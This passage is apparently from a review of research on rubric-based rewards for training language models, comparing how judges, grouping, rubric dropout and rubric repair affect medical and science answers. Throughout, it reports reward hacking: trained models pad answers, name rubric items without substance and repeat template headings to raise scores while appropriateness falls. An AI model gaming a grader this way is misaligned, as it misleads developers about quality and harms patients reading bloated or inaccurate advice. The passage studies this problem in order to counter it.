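A better judge did not make up for what the rubrics leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives the average ratings from the comparison without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

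| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics fits this result. Points that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the weight, and points about correctness or things to avoid made up 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, 35 percentage points, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

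Even in the comparison without rubrics, the judges' instructions favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The fall in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the rating depended on the number of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the "contains something" points had more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which is still worse for a patient, who can't tell which claims to ignore.

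### Easy points in place of essential ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it mainly to compensation. When easy points earn as much credit as an essential one, training does little to push a model toward covering the essential one.

Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical questions to test how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary, risky medical test had almost no effect. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice if it also named one more rubric item.

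They then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of shared criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. None of these criteria appeared in training.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
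|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| weighted sum of separate points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| weighted sum, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| same points, credited only in complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| one overall score with the whole list in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the ordinary sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but reduced appropriateness by more than half. One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying an emergency referral in verbose text. The model trained on rewritten groups met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

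Grouping the points without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the method of combining verdicts matters. But every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Credit still adds up across groups, and the model trained on rewritten groups wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's.

The researchers argue that length is not the cause, because halving the limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not rule out length. The collapse also depends on the task. On a common set of four general criteria, the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing.

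Missing criteria also appear to explain part of the loss. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the ordinary sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with rewritten groups. Adding the criterion and rewriting the groups together recovered 61% of the loss. The added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so the result probably overstates how much it would help elsewhere.

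Grouping does worse than the ordinary sum when answers need to be broad. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten groups scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the one trained on the ordinary sum, because it sometimes left out minor cases.

### Hidden and changing points

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observe that a fixed rubric gives a model a fixed target. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet a "well-organized" criterion on every prompt, regardless of the summary's content. Their method removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge grades all answers to a prompt against the same reduced list, so their rewards remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

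GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for training three sizes of Qwen3. During training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average score late in training.

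| Model size and field | Nothing hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding some of the rubric points usually raised scores, by up to 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. The 8B science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the rubric points were hidden, compared with 21.5 when none were. In medicine, hiding 60% of them lowered the score to 27.7, slightly below the result with the full rubric. Nearly every setting had only one training run, so small differences could be chance.

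Near-duplicate items weaken the method because if a rubric states one requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar items together raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Random removal also drops essential points. For the user whose carbon monoxide alarm has gone off, the warning to stop using the boiler would not count toward the reward at about half of the training steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential points from removal but did not test this.

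Stopping training earlier can help more than hiding rubric points. In science, the 8B model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising. A developer can pay for a stronger judge at intervals, or use a cheaper signal proposed by Mahmoud and colleagues. The model writes answers while given the rubric, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped improving. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

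### Other remedies and their costs

Negative points are the simplest remedy for a known fault, but answers can be wrong in many more ways than a rubric writer can foresee. A general criterion against errors or irrelevance covers more cases, but the judge has to find the faults itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge marked 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing the added point about appropriateness, and 82% after the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric, so the criterion does respond to padding. But a stronger judge reviewed a sample of the failures among the unaltered answers and marked 52% of them as unwarranted.

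Poor organisation is easier to handle with a positive point, such as "gives the recommendation in the first paragraph", but a model trained on such points may learn a template. In the dropout study, the model trained on the full rubric produced answers late in training that were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

A separate relevance measure applies to any answer and needs no list of faults. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied, measures the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. If eight of Answer D's twenty paragraphs are relevant, its relevance is 0.40, and its average of relevance and coverage is 0.70. Answer C, with full relevance and coverage of 0.55, averages 0.77 and now ranks higher. Measuring relevance requires another reading of the whole answer, and it doesn't detect repetition, since a third paragraph about insulation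 is still relevant. It also can't replace key points, because an answer with only one paragraph would get a perfect score if that paragraph were relevant.

Checking claims separately is the most direct way to find false statements outside the list. In ScholarQA-CS2, a judge lists the claims in each section and checks whether the cited sources fully support them. Each additional claim adds work, so the padded answers that most need checking take the most work to check. The method also needs excerpts from the sources. Checking all 16 answers to every training prompt would multiply the judge's work, so developers may have to limit the check to a sample or to periodic tests.

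Another option is to look for gaps before training. In RubricArmor, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, one model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every key point. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. On pairs of answers where the better one was known, grading with the revised rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. On one set of benchmarks, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 points, so most of the gain came from better points rather than more of them. Training on the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods.

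Building a rubric takes many model calls, but it only has to be done once. If the model wrongly finds fault with an answer, it can add a bad requirement to the list. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) repaired general rubrics in a similar way, and the share of deliberately deceptive answers that received high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%.
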